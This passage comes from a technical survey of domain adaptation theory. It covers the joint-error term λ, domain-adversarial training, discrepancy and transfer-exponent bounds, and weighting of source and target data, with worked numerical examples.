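To show that a shared rule and a small λ are not enough, they used a source that rarely produces inputs like the target's. In a numerical version, source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 1 between 0.85 and 0.95 and label 0 elsewhere. All target inputs lie between 0.95 and 1. Within that strip, source and target inputs alternate as before, so a single labelling rule can still give the target inputs either label. If their label is 0, the rule "always 0" errs only on 10% of the source, so $\lambda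 = 0.10$. If their label is 1, the cut-off 0.85 errs only on 5% of the source, so $\lambda = 0.05$. Narrower strips can make λ arbitrarily small, but the learner still cannot tell which label is right. The divergence is about 1.9 out of a maximum of 2, so the 2010 bound correctly gives no guarantee.

### Reweighting the source sample

One approach is to give more weight to the source examples that resemble the target. In 2009, Yishay Mansour and co-authors proposed choosing weights that bring the source sample as close as possible to the unlabelled target sample in HΔH-divergence, then running ERM on the weighted sample. In the strips example, this puts nearly all the weight on source inputs above 0.95, which have label 0. Ordinary ERM picks the cut-off 0.85 because that cut-off has the lowest source error. With large samples, the target errors are as follows.

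| Label of the target inputs | Ordinary ERM | ERM on the reweighted sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% |

The learner's data are the same in both rows, so they can't show whether reweighting will help. In the paper's example of failure, the same inputs have different labels in the source and target, which violates the covariate shift assumption. Alternating the points, as in the paper's proof, produces the same failure even when the source and target share the same labeling rule.

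### Training a network to shrink the divergence

These theorems take the inputs as given, but a neural network can learn a new representation of them. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, used this freedom to reduce the divergence during training, extending the method of *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks*. Their network has a feature extractor $g$, a label predictor $f$ and a domain classifier $c$, trained on the objective

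$$\min_{g,\,f}\ \max_{c}\ \bigl[L_S(f \circ g) - \mu\, L_{\text{dom}}(c \circ g)\bigr].$$

Here $L_S$ is the loss on labelled source examples, $L_{\text{dom}}$ is the domain classifier's loss at telling source from target, and $\mu > 0$ sets the balance between them. The domain classifier is trained to lower $L_{\text{dom}}$, while the feature extractor is trained to raise it. A gradient reversal layer between the two lets ordinary training software do both at once by passing features forward unchanged and multiplying the gradient by a negative number in the backward pass.

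The two losses stand in for the first two terms of the bound. By Lemma 2 of the 2010 paper, a domain classifier that can do no better than chance means an H-divergence of zero. Nothing in the objective stands in for λ. Ganin and colleagues do state that target error can be low only if some classifier does well on both domains. But they then conclude that low source error on an indistinguishable representation will carry over to the target, which requires a small λ for classifiers that see only the representation:

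$$\lambda(g) = \min_{f}\ \bigl[\varepsilon_S(f \circ g) + \varepsilon_T(f \circ g)\bigr].$$

Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka write the term this way in *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (2020) to show that it depends on $g$. Training changes $g$, so a λ that was small for the raw inputs can become large.

### Aligned domains with opposite labels

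*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which λ goes from 0 to 1. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2. A rule that assigns label 1 only between −1/2 and 3/2 classifies every input in both domains correctly, so $\lambda = 0$ for a class that contains intervals.

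Now let the representation slide the two domains on top of each other:

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} x + 1 & \text{if } x \le 0,\\ x - 1 & \text{if } x > 0.\end{cases}$$

Both domains become uniform between 0 and 1, so every measure of divergence between them is zero. But source points now have label 1 above 1/2, and target points have label 1 below 1/2. At every point of the representation the two domains have opposite labels, so any classifier is wrong there in exactly one of them. Therefore

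$$\varepsilon_S(h \circ g) + \varepsilon_T(h \circ g) = 1 \quad \text{for every } h.$$

A classifier with no source error gets every target input wrong.

The 2010 bound holds both before and after the slide. Before, the domains do not overlap, so half the divergence is 1 and λ is 0. Afterwards, the divergence is 0 and λ is 1. For a classifier with no source error, the bound is 1 both times, because alignment lowers the divergence term, which the learner can measure, and raises λ, which it cannot measure, by the same amount.

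Another representation works perfectly. It folds the line at 1/2 instead of sliding it, so that $x$ becomes $x + 1$ in the source and $2 - x$ in the target. Both domains are again uniform between 0 and 1, but now both have label 1 above 1/2, and λ stays at 0. The fold and the slide have the same source error and the same divergence, so domain-adversarial training does not favor either one. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019), which appeared at about the same time, also found that alignment can add error that the learner cannot observe.

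A more flexible feature extractor can align the domains wrongly in more ways. Chuang and colleagues added layers to the feature extractor of a domain-adversarial network and found that target error first fell and then rose. With handwritten digits as the source and the same digits on coloured backgrounds as the target, the deepest versions had 19.8% higher target error than the version with the best depth. Changing the size of the label predictor affected target error much less.

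### Different label proportions

In the example above, half the inputs in each domain have label 1. When this proportion differs between domains, perfect alignment always causes errors. Zhao and colleagues proved this with the Jensen-Shannon distance $d_{JS}$, which lies between 0 and 1. For two distributions, it is the square root of the average of their Kullback-Leibler divergences (in bits) from the distribution halfway between them.

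Write $Y$ for the true labels, $\hat Y$ for the classifier's predictions and $Z$ for the representation, with subscripts for the domain. The triangle inequality gives

$$d_{JS}(Y_S, Y_T) \le d_{JS}(Y_S, \hat Y_S) + d_{JS}(\hat Y_S, \hat Y_T) + d_{JS}(\hat Y_T, Y_T).$$

The middle term is at most $d_{JS}(Z_S, Z_T)$, because applying one classifier to both domains cannot make them easier to tell apart. The outer terms are at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon_S}$ and $\sqrt{\varepsilon_T}$. Since $(\sqrt a + \sqrt b)^2 \le 2(a + b)$, it follows that

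$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(d_{JS}(Y_S, Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S, Z_T)\bigr)^2$$

whenever the label distributions are at least as far apart as the representations.

Suppose that half of current users' mail is spam but only 10% of a new user's is. With perfect alignment, the theorem gives a lower bound of 7.3% on the sum of the source and target errors. A simpler argument gives a much higher bound. A filter on a perfectly aligned representation blocks the same share $q$ of mail in both domains. Its source error is at least $|q - 0.5|$ and its target error is at least $|q - 0.1|$, so their sum is at least 40%. If the alignment is imperfect, this bound falls by half the H-divergence.

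Zhao and colleagues point out that the theorem's lower bound is uninformative in the sliding example. The label proportions are equal there, so the bound is 0, although the errors sum to 1. They also claim that reducing source error on an aligned representation "will only increase the target error", which is more than the theorem shows. A lower source error raises the minimum possible target error, but if the actual target error is well above that minimum, it can still fall.

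They tested the idea by training domain-adversarial networks to recognize digits across three datasets with different digit frequencies. In all four source-target pairs they plotted, target accuracy rose quickly in about the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving. The decline fits the theorem, but it could also come from the network aligning one digit with another, which can happen even when the frequencies match.

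### When alignment does help

This is consistent with the 2010 theory, which includes λ because a small divergence is not enough. Alignment is justified if λ is small after the network has learned its representation, as with the fold. Ganin and colleagues improved on earlier results for product reviews and photographs of office objects, so this assumption is sometimes good enough in practice. But a small λ for the raw inputs does not guarantee a small λ for the learned representation. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) describes how discarding information in the representation makes the domains harder to tell apart but also leaves fewer classifiers that could work on both.

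Aligning each class separately is one way to make the assumption more specific. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) assumes that the features of spam have the same distribution in both domains, as do the features of legitimate mail, but that the proportion of spam may differ. A filter with no source error then has no target error. The fold satisfies this condition and the slide violates it, but telling which case applies again requires target labels.

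Recent alignment papers still depend on such assumptions. *Geometric Moment Alignment for Domain Adaptation via Siegel Embeddings* (2025) treats only cases where the difference between the labelling rules is zero, and states that alignment would not be enough otherwise. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also states that alignment does not help, however much is done, if the best shared classifier is bad.

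### Attempts to replace or estimate λ

Zhao and colleagues also proposed an upper bound that replaces λ with the labelling-rule term from Theorem 1 of the 2010 paper and uses a divergence like the HΔH one. They state it for any class $H$, but target B is a counterexample. The source and target B share a labelling rule, so that term is 0 and the bound on the target error of "always 0" is 0.1%, but the actual error is 100%. The lemma they use for the divergence compares only hypotheses in $H$, so the proof works only if the labelling rules are also in $H$. In that case, λ is never larger than the term that replaces it, because the target's labelling rule is a candidate for the joint hypothesis and has no target error.

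Others try to estimate λ during training. *A General Upper Bound for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019) bounds it by how often the source's rule is wrong on target inputs, which still depends on the unknown target rule. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) replaces the unknown target labels with pseudo-labels, which are a model's own predictions treated as true labels. *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* (2026) adds pseudo-labels progressively as it aligns inputs and labels together. Pseudo-labels can help when most of them are right. In the sliding example they would all be wrong, but they would match the classifier's predictions exactly, so the estimated joint error would be 0 instead of 1.

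Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, bound the error of one trained classifier $\hat h$ instead of every hypothesis in $H$. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with $\hat h$ on the source and disagree with it on the target as much as possible. They then assume that the true labels are no worse for $\hat h$ than the critic is. If $h'$ is the critic, the bound without its sampling term is

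$$\varepsilon_T(\hat h) \le \varepsilon_S(\hat h) + \varepsilon_T(\hat h, h') - \varepsilon_S(\hat h, h').$$

The bound has no λ, but it relies instead on an assumption about the critic, which fails for target B. Across 11 image datasets, the tighter version of the bound held in 98.9% of cases for networks trained without a domain classifier and in 75% for domain-adversarial networks. Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted this drop, because a critic that agrees with $\hat h$ on the source and disagrees with it on the target can be used to tell the domains apart, which domain-adversarial training prevents. On the sliding representation, no critic could detect any difference, and the bound would be 0 for a classifier that is always wrong on the target.

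Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, put λ back into this bound and note that calculating it requires target labels. They then set it to zero by assuming that both domains share a labelling rule. This assumption makes λ zero only if the shared rule belongs to $H$. Target B, for example, has a shared rule but a λ near 1. Their method reduces the critic's disagreement where the domains overlap. Without domain-adversarial training, this cut the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but the share of cases in which the bound held fell from 98.9% to 93.4%.

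The critic can also fail because of the loss used to find it. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, proved that with more than two classes, the losses used in both papers can miss the largest disagreement even with unlimited data, which makes the bound too low. Their replacement loss found the largest disagreement of the losses compared in almost 80% of 130 tests. But when they set the allowed chance of failure very low, the bounds still failed more often than allowed. Although a better loss finds a better critic, the true labels could still be worse than that critic.

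Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, replace the worst case with a probability distribution over possible tasks. They measure how uncertain the target labels remain once the learner has seen its data, and prove that this uncertainty sets a lower bound on any learner's average error. If targets A and B are equally likely, each target label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and no learner can average below 50% error. If A has a probability of 99%, always predicting 0 gives an average error of 1%. The training data are the same in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from what the learner knew about the tasks beforehand.

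## Do other divergences give tighter bounds?

The 2010 paper left open whether the HΔH-divergence allows tighter bounds that adapt to the data, or whether another divergence would do better. Two steps in its proof seem to leave room for improvement. One adds the ideal hypothesis's source error to the bound even when the classifier makes the same errors, and the other replaces the classifier and the ideal hypothesis with the worst pair in $H$. Later bounds tighten these steps, and some compare the source and target errors by a ratio instead of a difference.

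### Discrepancy distance

Part of an answer was already in print. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, defined a distance for any loss function $L$. Write $L_D(h, h')$ for the average loss between the outputs of $h$ and $h'$ on domain $D$. The discrepancy distance is

$$\mathrm{disc}_L(D_S, D_T) = \max_{h, h' \in H} \bigl|L_S(h, h') - L_T(h, h')\bigr|.$$

For classification error, this is half the HΔH-divergence, so the distance itself is new only for other losses, such as the absolute or squared error of a predicted price.

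The way of estimating it is new for classification too. Suppose that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and that the learner has $m'$ unlabelled inputs from each domain. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\mathrm{disc}_L(D_S, D_T) \le \mathrm{disc}_L(U_S, U_T) + 2R_S(L_H) + 2R_T(L_H) + 6\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2m'}}.$$

Here $L_H$ contains the function $x \mapsto L(h(x), h'(x))$ for every pair of hypotheses $h, h'$. The terms $R_S$ and $R_T$ are the Rademacher complexities of $L_H$ on the two samples, defined with an absolute value around the randomly signed sum. The learner can compute both complexities from its data.

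The added terms can be larger than the VC term in Theorem 2. For the cut-offs in the 100-cell example, with 10,000 inputs per domain and 95% confidence, they total about 0.15, while 0.097 is enough for Theorem 2.

Mansour and colleagues also changed the rest of the bound. Let $h_S^*$ and $h_T^*$ be the best hypotheses on the source and on the target. For classification error,

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_T(h_T^*) + \varepsilon_S(h, h_S^*) + \mathrm{disc}(D_S, D_T) + \varepsilon_S(h_S^*, h_T^*).$$

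If the ideal hypothesis has 5% error in each domain and the divergence is zero, this lowers the bound from 15% to 5%. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, point out the same factor of three in a bound for ERM. Even with no shift, the HΔH version allows three times the lowest error in $H$, while the cruder total-variation bound allows only the lowest error itself.

Neither bound is always better. Suppose $H$ contains two filters that disagree on half of source mail and 1% of target mail. The first is perfect on the source and the second on the target, so the first filter's target error is 1%. The 2010 bound on that error is $0 + 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.50$. The new bound is 0.99, because the large source disagreement appears in both the discrepancy and the last term.

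The new bound also requires the loss to obey the triangle inequality, and squared error does not. For squared error, Mansour and colleagues instead compared a model trained on the source sample with one trained on a labelled target sample. If both come from kernel ridge regression with regularization strength $r$, their losses on any input differ by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\mathrm{disc}/r}$. This assumes that the target's labelling rule belongs to $H$ and matches the source's rule on the source sample. Squared error does make the discrepancy easy to compute for linear functions. If the weight vectors have length at most 1, the discrepancy equals four times the largest absolute eigenvalue of the difference between the two domains' second-moment matrices.

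### Fixing the trained classifier

Someone about to deploy a classifier $h$ needs a bound for that classifier, not for every pair in $H$. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, therefore kept $h$ fixed and searched only for a second hypothesis. Their disparity discrepancy is

$$d_h(D_S, D_T) = \sup_{h' \in H} \bigl[\varepsilon_T(h, h') - \varepsilon_S(h, h')\bigr].$$

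The proof of Theorem 2 still works with this quantity in place of half the HΔH-divergence:

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + d_h(D_S, D_T) + \lambda.$$

The divergence $d_h$ never exceeds half the HΔH-divergence because it has no absolute value and only one free hypothesis. Rosenfeld and Garg train a critic to search for the maximizing $h'$, but their bound has no λ. For target B and the rule "always 0", $d_h$ is 0.001 and λ accounts for nearly all of the error.

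Neural networks give each class a score, and training usually rewards a clear lead for the right one. Zhang and colleagues built this into the bound. The margin of a scoring function $f$ at an input with label $y$ is half the difference between the score for $y$ and the highest other score. The margin loss is 1 when the margin is zero or negative and falls in a straight line to 0 at a threshold $\theta$, so a correct prediction with a narrow lead still costs something. Using this loss for the source error, the disagreements and λ gives

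$$\varepsilon_T(f) \le \varepsilon_S^{\theta}(f) + d_f^{\theta}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda_\theta.$$

A larger $\theta$ raises the source loss and $\lambda_\theta$, but shrinks the terms that account for estimating the bound's quantities from samples. Those terms are large. One multiplies a Rademacher complexity by $2c^2/\theta$, where $c$ is the number of classes, so with 31 classes the factor is $1{,}922/\theta$.

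The idea worked well as a training method. Zhang and colleagues replaced the domain classifier of a domain-adversarial network with a second label classifier that learns to agree with the first on the source and disagree with it on the target. The feature extractor learns to prevent this. The table gives average accuracy on two collections of object photographs and drawings.

| Method | Office-31 | Office-Home |
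|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 76.1% | 46.1% |
| Domain-adversarial network | 82.2% | 57.6% |
| Margin disparity discrepancy | 88.9% | 68.1% |

On Office-31, accuracy rose from 87.6% to 88.9% as the margin setting increased from 1 to 4, then fell to 88.6% at 6. This fits the trade-off in the bound, though the differences are small.

The bound can be large even when accuracy is high. When Zhang and colleagues trained only the second classifier and kept the features fixed, the margin disparity discrepancy soon reached 1, its maximum. The network was flexible enough to agree with the first classifier throughout the source and disagree with it throughout the target. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) describes this as a general problem, in which both the HΔH-divergence and the disparity discrepancy become meaningless when the hypothesis class is as large as a deep network's.

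### A source that covers the target

Adding any divergence to the source error also has a problem. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) illustrates it with cut-off rules. Source inputs are uniform between 0 and 2, target inputs between 0 and 1, and in both domains the correct label is 1 when $x \ge 0.5$.

At every target input, the source density is half the target density, so any mistake counts at most twice as much on the target, and $\varepsilon_T(h) \le 2\varepsilon_S(h)$ for every $h$. But the interval from 0 to 1 has probability 1/2 in the source and 1 in the target, so half the HΔH-divergence is 0.5. The results for the cut-off 0.52 are as follows.

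| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Source error | 1% |
| Target error | 2% |
| HΔH bound | 51% |
| Disparity discrepancy bound | 27% |
| Twice the source error | 2% |

More source data cannot bring the HΔH bound below 50%. But with 1,000 labelled source examples, any cut-off that classifies them all correctly has a target error of at most 0.74%, with 95% confidence.

If we swap the domains and move the correct cut-off to 1.5, the source inputs lie between 0 and 1 and all have label 0. Cut-offs of 1 and 1.5 then both have zero source error, so a learner cannot tell them apart, but a cut-off of 1 has a target error of 25%. The divergence is symmetric, so it is the same as before the swap, but now no amount of source data can rule out the cut-off of 1.

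### The transfer exponent

Hanneke and Kpotufe replaced the divergence with a condition on how quickly target error falls as source error falls. Let $\mathcal{E}_D(h)$ be the excess error of $h$, its error on $D$ minus the lowest error in $H$. A number $\rho > 0$ is a transfer exponent from source to target if, for some constant $C$,

$$\mathcal{E}_T(h)^{\rho} \le C\,\mathcal{E}_S(h) \quad \text{for every } h \in H.$$

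In the covering example, $\rho = 1$ and $C = 2$. The exponent is larger when source inputs are rare near the correct boundary. If the source density falls linearly to zero there while the target density stays constant, misplacing a cut-off by a small distance $t$ adds error proportional to $t$ on the target but to $t^2$ on the source, so $\rho = 2$. The domains need not overlap. For example, $\rho = 1$ for linear classifiers through the origin when source and target inputs are spread evenly over two spheres of different sizes.

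The exponent determines how fast a learner can improve. With $m$ labelled source examples and $m_T$ labelled target examples, Hanneke and Kpotufe proved that the best guaranteed excess error is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\min\left\{\left(\frac{d}{m}\right)^{\frac{1}{(2-\beta_S)\rho}},\ \left(\frac{d}{m_T}\right)^{\frac{1}{2-\beta_T}}\right\}.$$

The numbers $\beta_S$ and $\beta_T$ describe label noise, from 0 (unrestricted) to 1 (mild). If both domains are equally noisy, $m$ source examples are worth roughly $m^{1/\rho}$ target examples. For $\rho = 2$, 10,000 emails from current users are worth about 100 from the new user. If source inputs are concentrated near the boundary, $\rho$ can be below 1, and source examples are then worth more than target ones.

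Because the rate is a minimum, a learner could reach it using only one of its two samples, if it knew which one to use. Hanneke and Kpotufe's method works without this knowledge. It finds the hypotheses whose error on the target sample is close to the lowest, then picks the one with the least error on the source sample.

The exponent describes how fast transfer can be, but it does not provide a certificate because the learner seldom knows $\rho$ or $C$. A finite exponent also requires the best source hypothesis to be among the best on the target, and target B has no finite exponent.

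Hanneke and Kpotufe (2024), in *Help Me Help You*, which they revised in October 2026, put these measures on a common scale. Their weak modulus is the largest target excess error among hypotheses with source excess error at most $e$:

$$\delta(e) = \sup\{\mathcal{E}_T(h) : h \in H,\ \mathcal{E}_S(h) \le e\}.$$

The discrepancy and HΔH bounds, the transfer exponent and a Wasserstein bound all give upper limits on the modulus $\delta$. In the covering example, $\delta(0.01) = 0.02$, while the HΔH limit is 0.51. Combining source and target samples can work much better than using either alone, but no bound based on $\delta$ accounts for this gain. Suppose two image classifiers are perfect on the source, but one relies on background colours that are misleading on the target. Then $\delta$ is large at every $e$. However, a few target labels can rule out that classifier, and the large source sample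 then helps to choose among the rest. With a convex loss and a convex class, as in linear regression, this gain never occurs.

### Wasserstein distances and f-divergences

The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the smallest average distance that inputs have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the 100-cell example it is only 0.01, although the total variation is at its maximum. A bound based on $W_1$ needs hypotheses that change gradually, since moving an input slightly must not change its prediction much. The version that Hanneke and Kpotufe discuss is for squared error, with predictions between $-M$ and $M$ that change by at most $\ell$ per unit of distance:

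$$\mathcal{E}_T(h) \le \mathcal{E}_S(h) + 8M\ell\, W_1(D_S, D_T).$$

It also assumes that the average label at each input is the same in both domains and that some member of $H$ predicts it exactly. With $M = 1$ and $W_1 = 0.01$, the added term is 0.16 if $\ell = 2$ and 1.6 if $\ell = 20$. A hard cut-off jumps from one label to the other, so no finite $\ell$ works for it.

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) extends this approach to labelling rules that differ between domains and may be random. The bound adds two terms, a transport distance between the source and target inputs and a measure of how much the labels of matched inputs differ. Each is multiplied by a limit on how sharply the loss or the hypothesis can change. One can estimate both quantities from finite samples, but the second requires target labels. Targets A and B have identical inputs, so they differ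 only in the second term.

The f-divergences, which include the Kullback-Leibler divergence, average a function of the ratio between two densities. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from target to source is finite only if the source can produce every kind of input the target does, so it is infinite in the 100-cell example. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) uses a version that depends on $H$ and on the classifier under study, much like the disparity discrepancy, but the resulting bound still adds λ.

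A tighter divergence cannot remove the need for label information. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, derived an equality instead of a bound. For cross-entropy loss and the best source predictor on a given representation, target risk equals source risk plus one term for the change in inputs and another for the change in labels given the representation. Even with this equality, the learner cannot calculate the last term without target labels.

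### Tests that can reject a target

In *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024) proved that the discrepancy distance between input distributions is hard to compute in general. They gave efficient tests for a localized version, which compares a fixed classifier only with hypotheses in a chosen neighbourhood of it. Like the disparity discrepancy, this version counts only increases in disagreement from source to target.

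Their tests are for a learner that either rejects the target or outputs a classifier with a guarantee. The learner must accept with high probability whenever the two input distributions are equal, which prevents it from rejecting everything. If a single rule in $H$ labels both domains without error, the classifier it outputs is guaranteed to have a target error of at most a chosen $\epsilon$. Otherwise the guarantee includes λ, so the classifier can still fail on a target like B.

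Work in 2026 has clarified how such tests affect error bounds and running time. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives learners that also accept shifts up to a tolerance $\tau$, with a target error of at most λ plus the lowest source error in $H$ plus $4\sqrt{\tau} + \epsilon$. A tolerance of 0.01 adds 40 percentage points to this bound, and a tolerance of 0.0001 adds 4. These algorithms rely on a well-behaved source distribution, such as a Gaussian. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that without any such assumption, even linear classifiers face known barriers to efficient learning. For linear classifiers and Gaussian source inputs, *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a learner whose running time is the number of input dimensions raised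 to a power of roughly $1/\epsilon^2$, which is on the order of 100 for $\epsilon = 0.1$.

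## What do the 2010 bounds say about data from several domains?

Without target labels, every bound so far depends on an assumption about how the target is labelled. Even a few target labels reduce that dependence. Once the new email user has marked some messages as spam, the learner can train on them together with the much larger collection from current users. Ben-David and colleagues proved bounds for this case and for training on several sources.

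### Adding a few target labels

Suppose the learner has $m$ labelled examples, and a fraction $\beta$ of them come from the target. It chooses the hypothesis $\hat h$ in $H$ that minimizes a weighted training error:

$$\hat\varepsilon_\alpha(h) = \alpha\,\hat\varepsilon_T(h) + (1-\alpha)\,\hat\varepsilon_S(h).$$

The learner ignores the source when $\alpha = 1$, ignores the target labels when $\alpha = 0$, and weights every example equally when $\alpha = \beta$. If 1,000 of 10,000 emails come from the new user, then $\beta = 0.1$, and setting $\alpha = 0.5$ makes each of that user's emails count nine times as much as anyone else's.

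Write $A$ for the total divergence, which combines the estimated HΔH-divergence, the allowance for estimating it from $m'$ unlabelled inputs per domain, and the joint error:

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}\hat d_{H\Delta H}(U_S, U_T) + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(2m') + \ln(4/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda.$$

Let $h_T^*$ be the hypothesis in $H$ with the lowest target error. Theorem 3 of the 2010 paper then holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

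$$\varepsilon_T(\hat h) \le \varepsilon_T(h_T^*) + 4\sqrt{\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{1-\beta}}\,\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(2(m+1)) + 2\ln(8/\delta)}{m}} + 2(1-\alpha)A.$$

The last term comes from the single-source bound. The weighted error of any $h$ differs from its target error by $(1-\alpha)\,|\varepsilon_S(h) - \varepsilon_T(h)|$, which is at most $(1-\alpha)A$. The proof applies this limit to both $\hat h$ and $h_T^*$, which gives the factor of 2.

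The square root containing $\alpha$ and $\beta$ comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality to examples with unequal weights. It is 1 when $\alpha = \beta$ and larger otherwise. In the email example it is 1.67 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 3.16 at $\alpha = 1$, where the learner uses only 1,000 of its 10,000 emails. Raising $\alpha$ above $\beta$ makes the training error a noisier estimate but reduces the penalty for using data from a different domain.

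### When do source data stop helping?

To find the best $\alpha$, Ben-David and colleagues dropped constants and logarithms from the sampling term, leaving

$$f(\alpha) = 2\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\sqrt{\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{1-\beta}} + 2(1-\alpha)A.$$

This function is convex, so $\alpha = 1$ is the best choice exactly when $f$ is not rising there. With $m_T = \beta m$ target examples, the slope at $\alpha = 1$ is

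$$f'(1) = 2\sqrt{\frac{d}{m_T}} - 2A,$$

which is zero or negative when

$$m_T \ge \frac{d}{A^2}.$$

Once the number of target examples exceeds this threshold, giving the source any weight makes the bound worse, however many source examples there are. For linear classifiers with $d = 1{,}601$ and $A = 0.715$, values chosen to resemble the paper's product reviews, the threshold is about 3,130 target examples. Halving $A$ would quadruple the threshold.

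Below the threshold, the best weight depends on both sample sizes. With 1,000 target and 10,000 source examples, $f$ is lowest when the target gets about 27% of the weight, compared with 9% if every example counts equally. Ben-David and colleagues also describe a second threshold, below which a source sample is too small to be worth using. Their formula for the best $\alpha$ has no such threshold, because it gives a value below 1 whenever $m_T < d/A^2$ and there are any source data. With 1,000 target and 100 source examples, the source still gets about 4% of the weight.

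The figure of 3,130 shows how the trade-off scales and is not a guarantee. Restoring the constants and logarithms of Theorem 3, at 95% confidence, raises the threshold above 330,000. At the simplified threshold, $f$ equals $2A = 1.43$, which is larger than any classifier's error can be.

### The product-review experiment

Ben-David and colleagues checked whether real error follows the shape of $f$, using their Amazon reviews. They counted reviews with one or two stars as negative and those with four or five as positive, and discarded the rest. Apparel was the target, and the sources were other categories, such as books and DVDs. They trained linear classifiers with many values of $\alpha$ and plotted the test error on apparel beside an approximation to the bound:

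$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}\left(\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{1-\beta}\right)} + (1-\alpha)\,\zeta.$$

Here $\zeta$ is the divergence estimated with a linear domain classifier. The experiments varied the source's divergence from the target, the number of apparel reviews and the number of source reviews, one at a time.

The two sets of curves had similar shapes, both roughly convex, and the $\alpha$ that minimized the approximation also gave a low test error each time. Sources further from apparel led to more errors. Extra apparel reviews reduced the error and moved the best $\alpha$ towards 1, and once there were enough of them, adding source reviews no longer helped.

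The curves differed in height. For books and DVDs, $\zeta$ alone was well above 0.5, so the approximation predicted a higher error rate than random guessing would give. A learner could still use such a curve to choose $\alpha$, since that requires only the location of its minimum.

The approximation also omits λ, which Ben-David and colleagues judged negligible because a classifier that weights words of praise positively and words of complaint negatively should work for any product. That is plausible for reviews, but they gave no figure for λ, and it affects the choice of $\alpha$ as well as the height of the curve. If λ were 0.10, $A$ would rise from 0.715 to 0.815 and the threshold would fall from 3,130 to about 2,410.

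### Two bounds for *k* sources

Now suppose that the learner has $k$ labelled sources and that source $j$ supplies a fraction $\beta_j$ of the $m$ examples. The learner gives source $j$ a weight $\alpha_j$, fixed in advance, with the weights adding up to 1. It then minimizes the weighted training error $\sum_j \alpha_j \hat\varepsilon_j(h)$. Both of the 2010 bounds for this setting have the same sampling term:

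$$\Omega = 4\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^k \frac{\alpha_j^2}{\beta_j}}\,\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(2(m+1)) + \ln(4/\delta)}{m}}.$$

These constants follow from the proof in the paper's appendix. The main text prints different ones.

Theorem 4 compares each source with the target separately. If $\lambda_j$ is the joint error for source $j$ and the target, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\varepsilon_T(\hat h) \le \varepsilon_T(h_T^*) + \Omega + \sum_{j=1}^k \alpha_j\bigl(2\lambda_j + d_{H\Delta H}(D_j, D_T)\bigr).$$

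Theorem 5 first combines the sources into a mixture $D_\alpha$, which produces an input from source $j$ with probability $\alpha_j$:

$$\varepsilon_T(\hat h) \le \varepsilon_T(h_T^*) + \Omega + 2\lambda_\alpha + d_{H\Delta H}(D_\alpha, D_T).$$

Here $\lambda_\alpha$ is the smallest sum of target error and weighted source error that any single hypothesis achieves. If there are two sources and one is the target itself, the bound is essentially Theorem 3.

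Theorem 5's divergence term is never larger than Theorem 4's, because a source that produces too many inputs of some kind can cancel out one that produces too few. But its joint-error term is never smaller, because only Theorem 4 allows a different ideal hypothesis for each source.

The joint errors can matter more. Suppose newsletters make up 20% of the mail of two current users, one of whom wants them while the other reports them as spam. A new user receives none. $H$ contains two filters, one that blocks newsletters and one that lets them through, and neither makes any other mistakes. For each current user, one of the filters makes no mistakes on that user's mail or the new user's, so $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 0$. But with equal weights, either filter is wrong on 10% of the combined mail, so $\lambda_\alpha = 0.10$. The divergence is 0.4 in both theorems, so the terms after $\Omega$ add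 up to 0.4 in Theorem 4 and 0.6 in Theorem 5.

### Two halves of an interval

An example with cut-off rules shows how much the mixture can help. Inputs are uniform between 0 and ½ in the first source, between ½ and 1 in the second, and between 0 and 1 in the target. The same cut-off rule in $H$ labels all three domains, so every joint error is 0.

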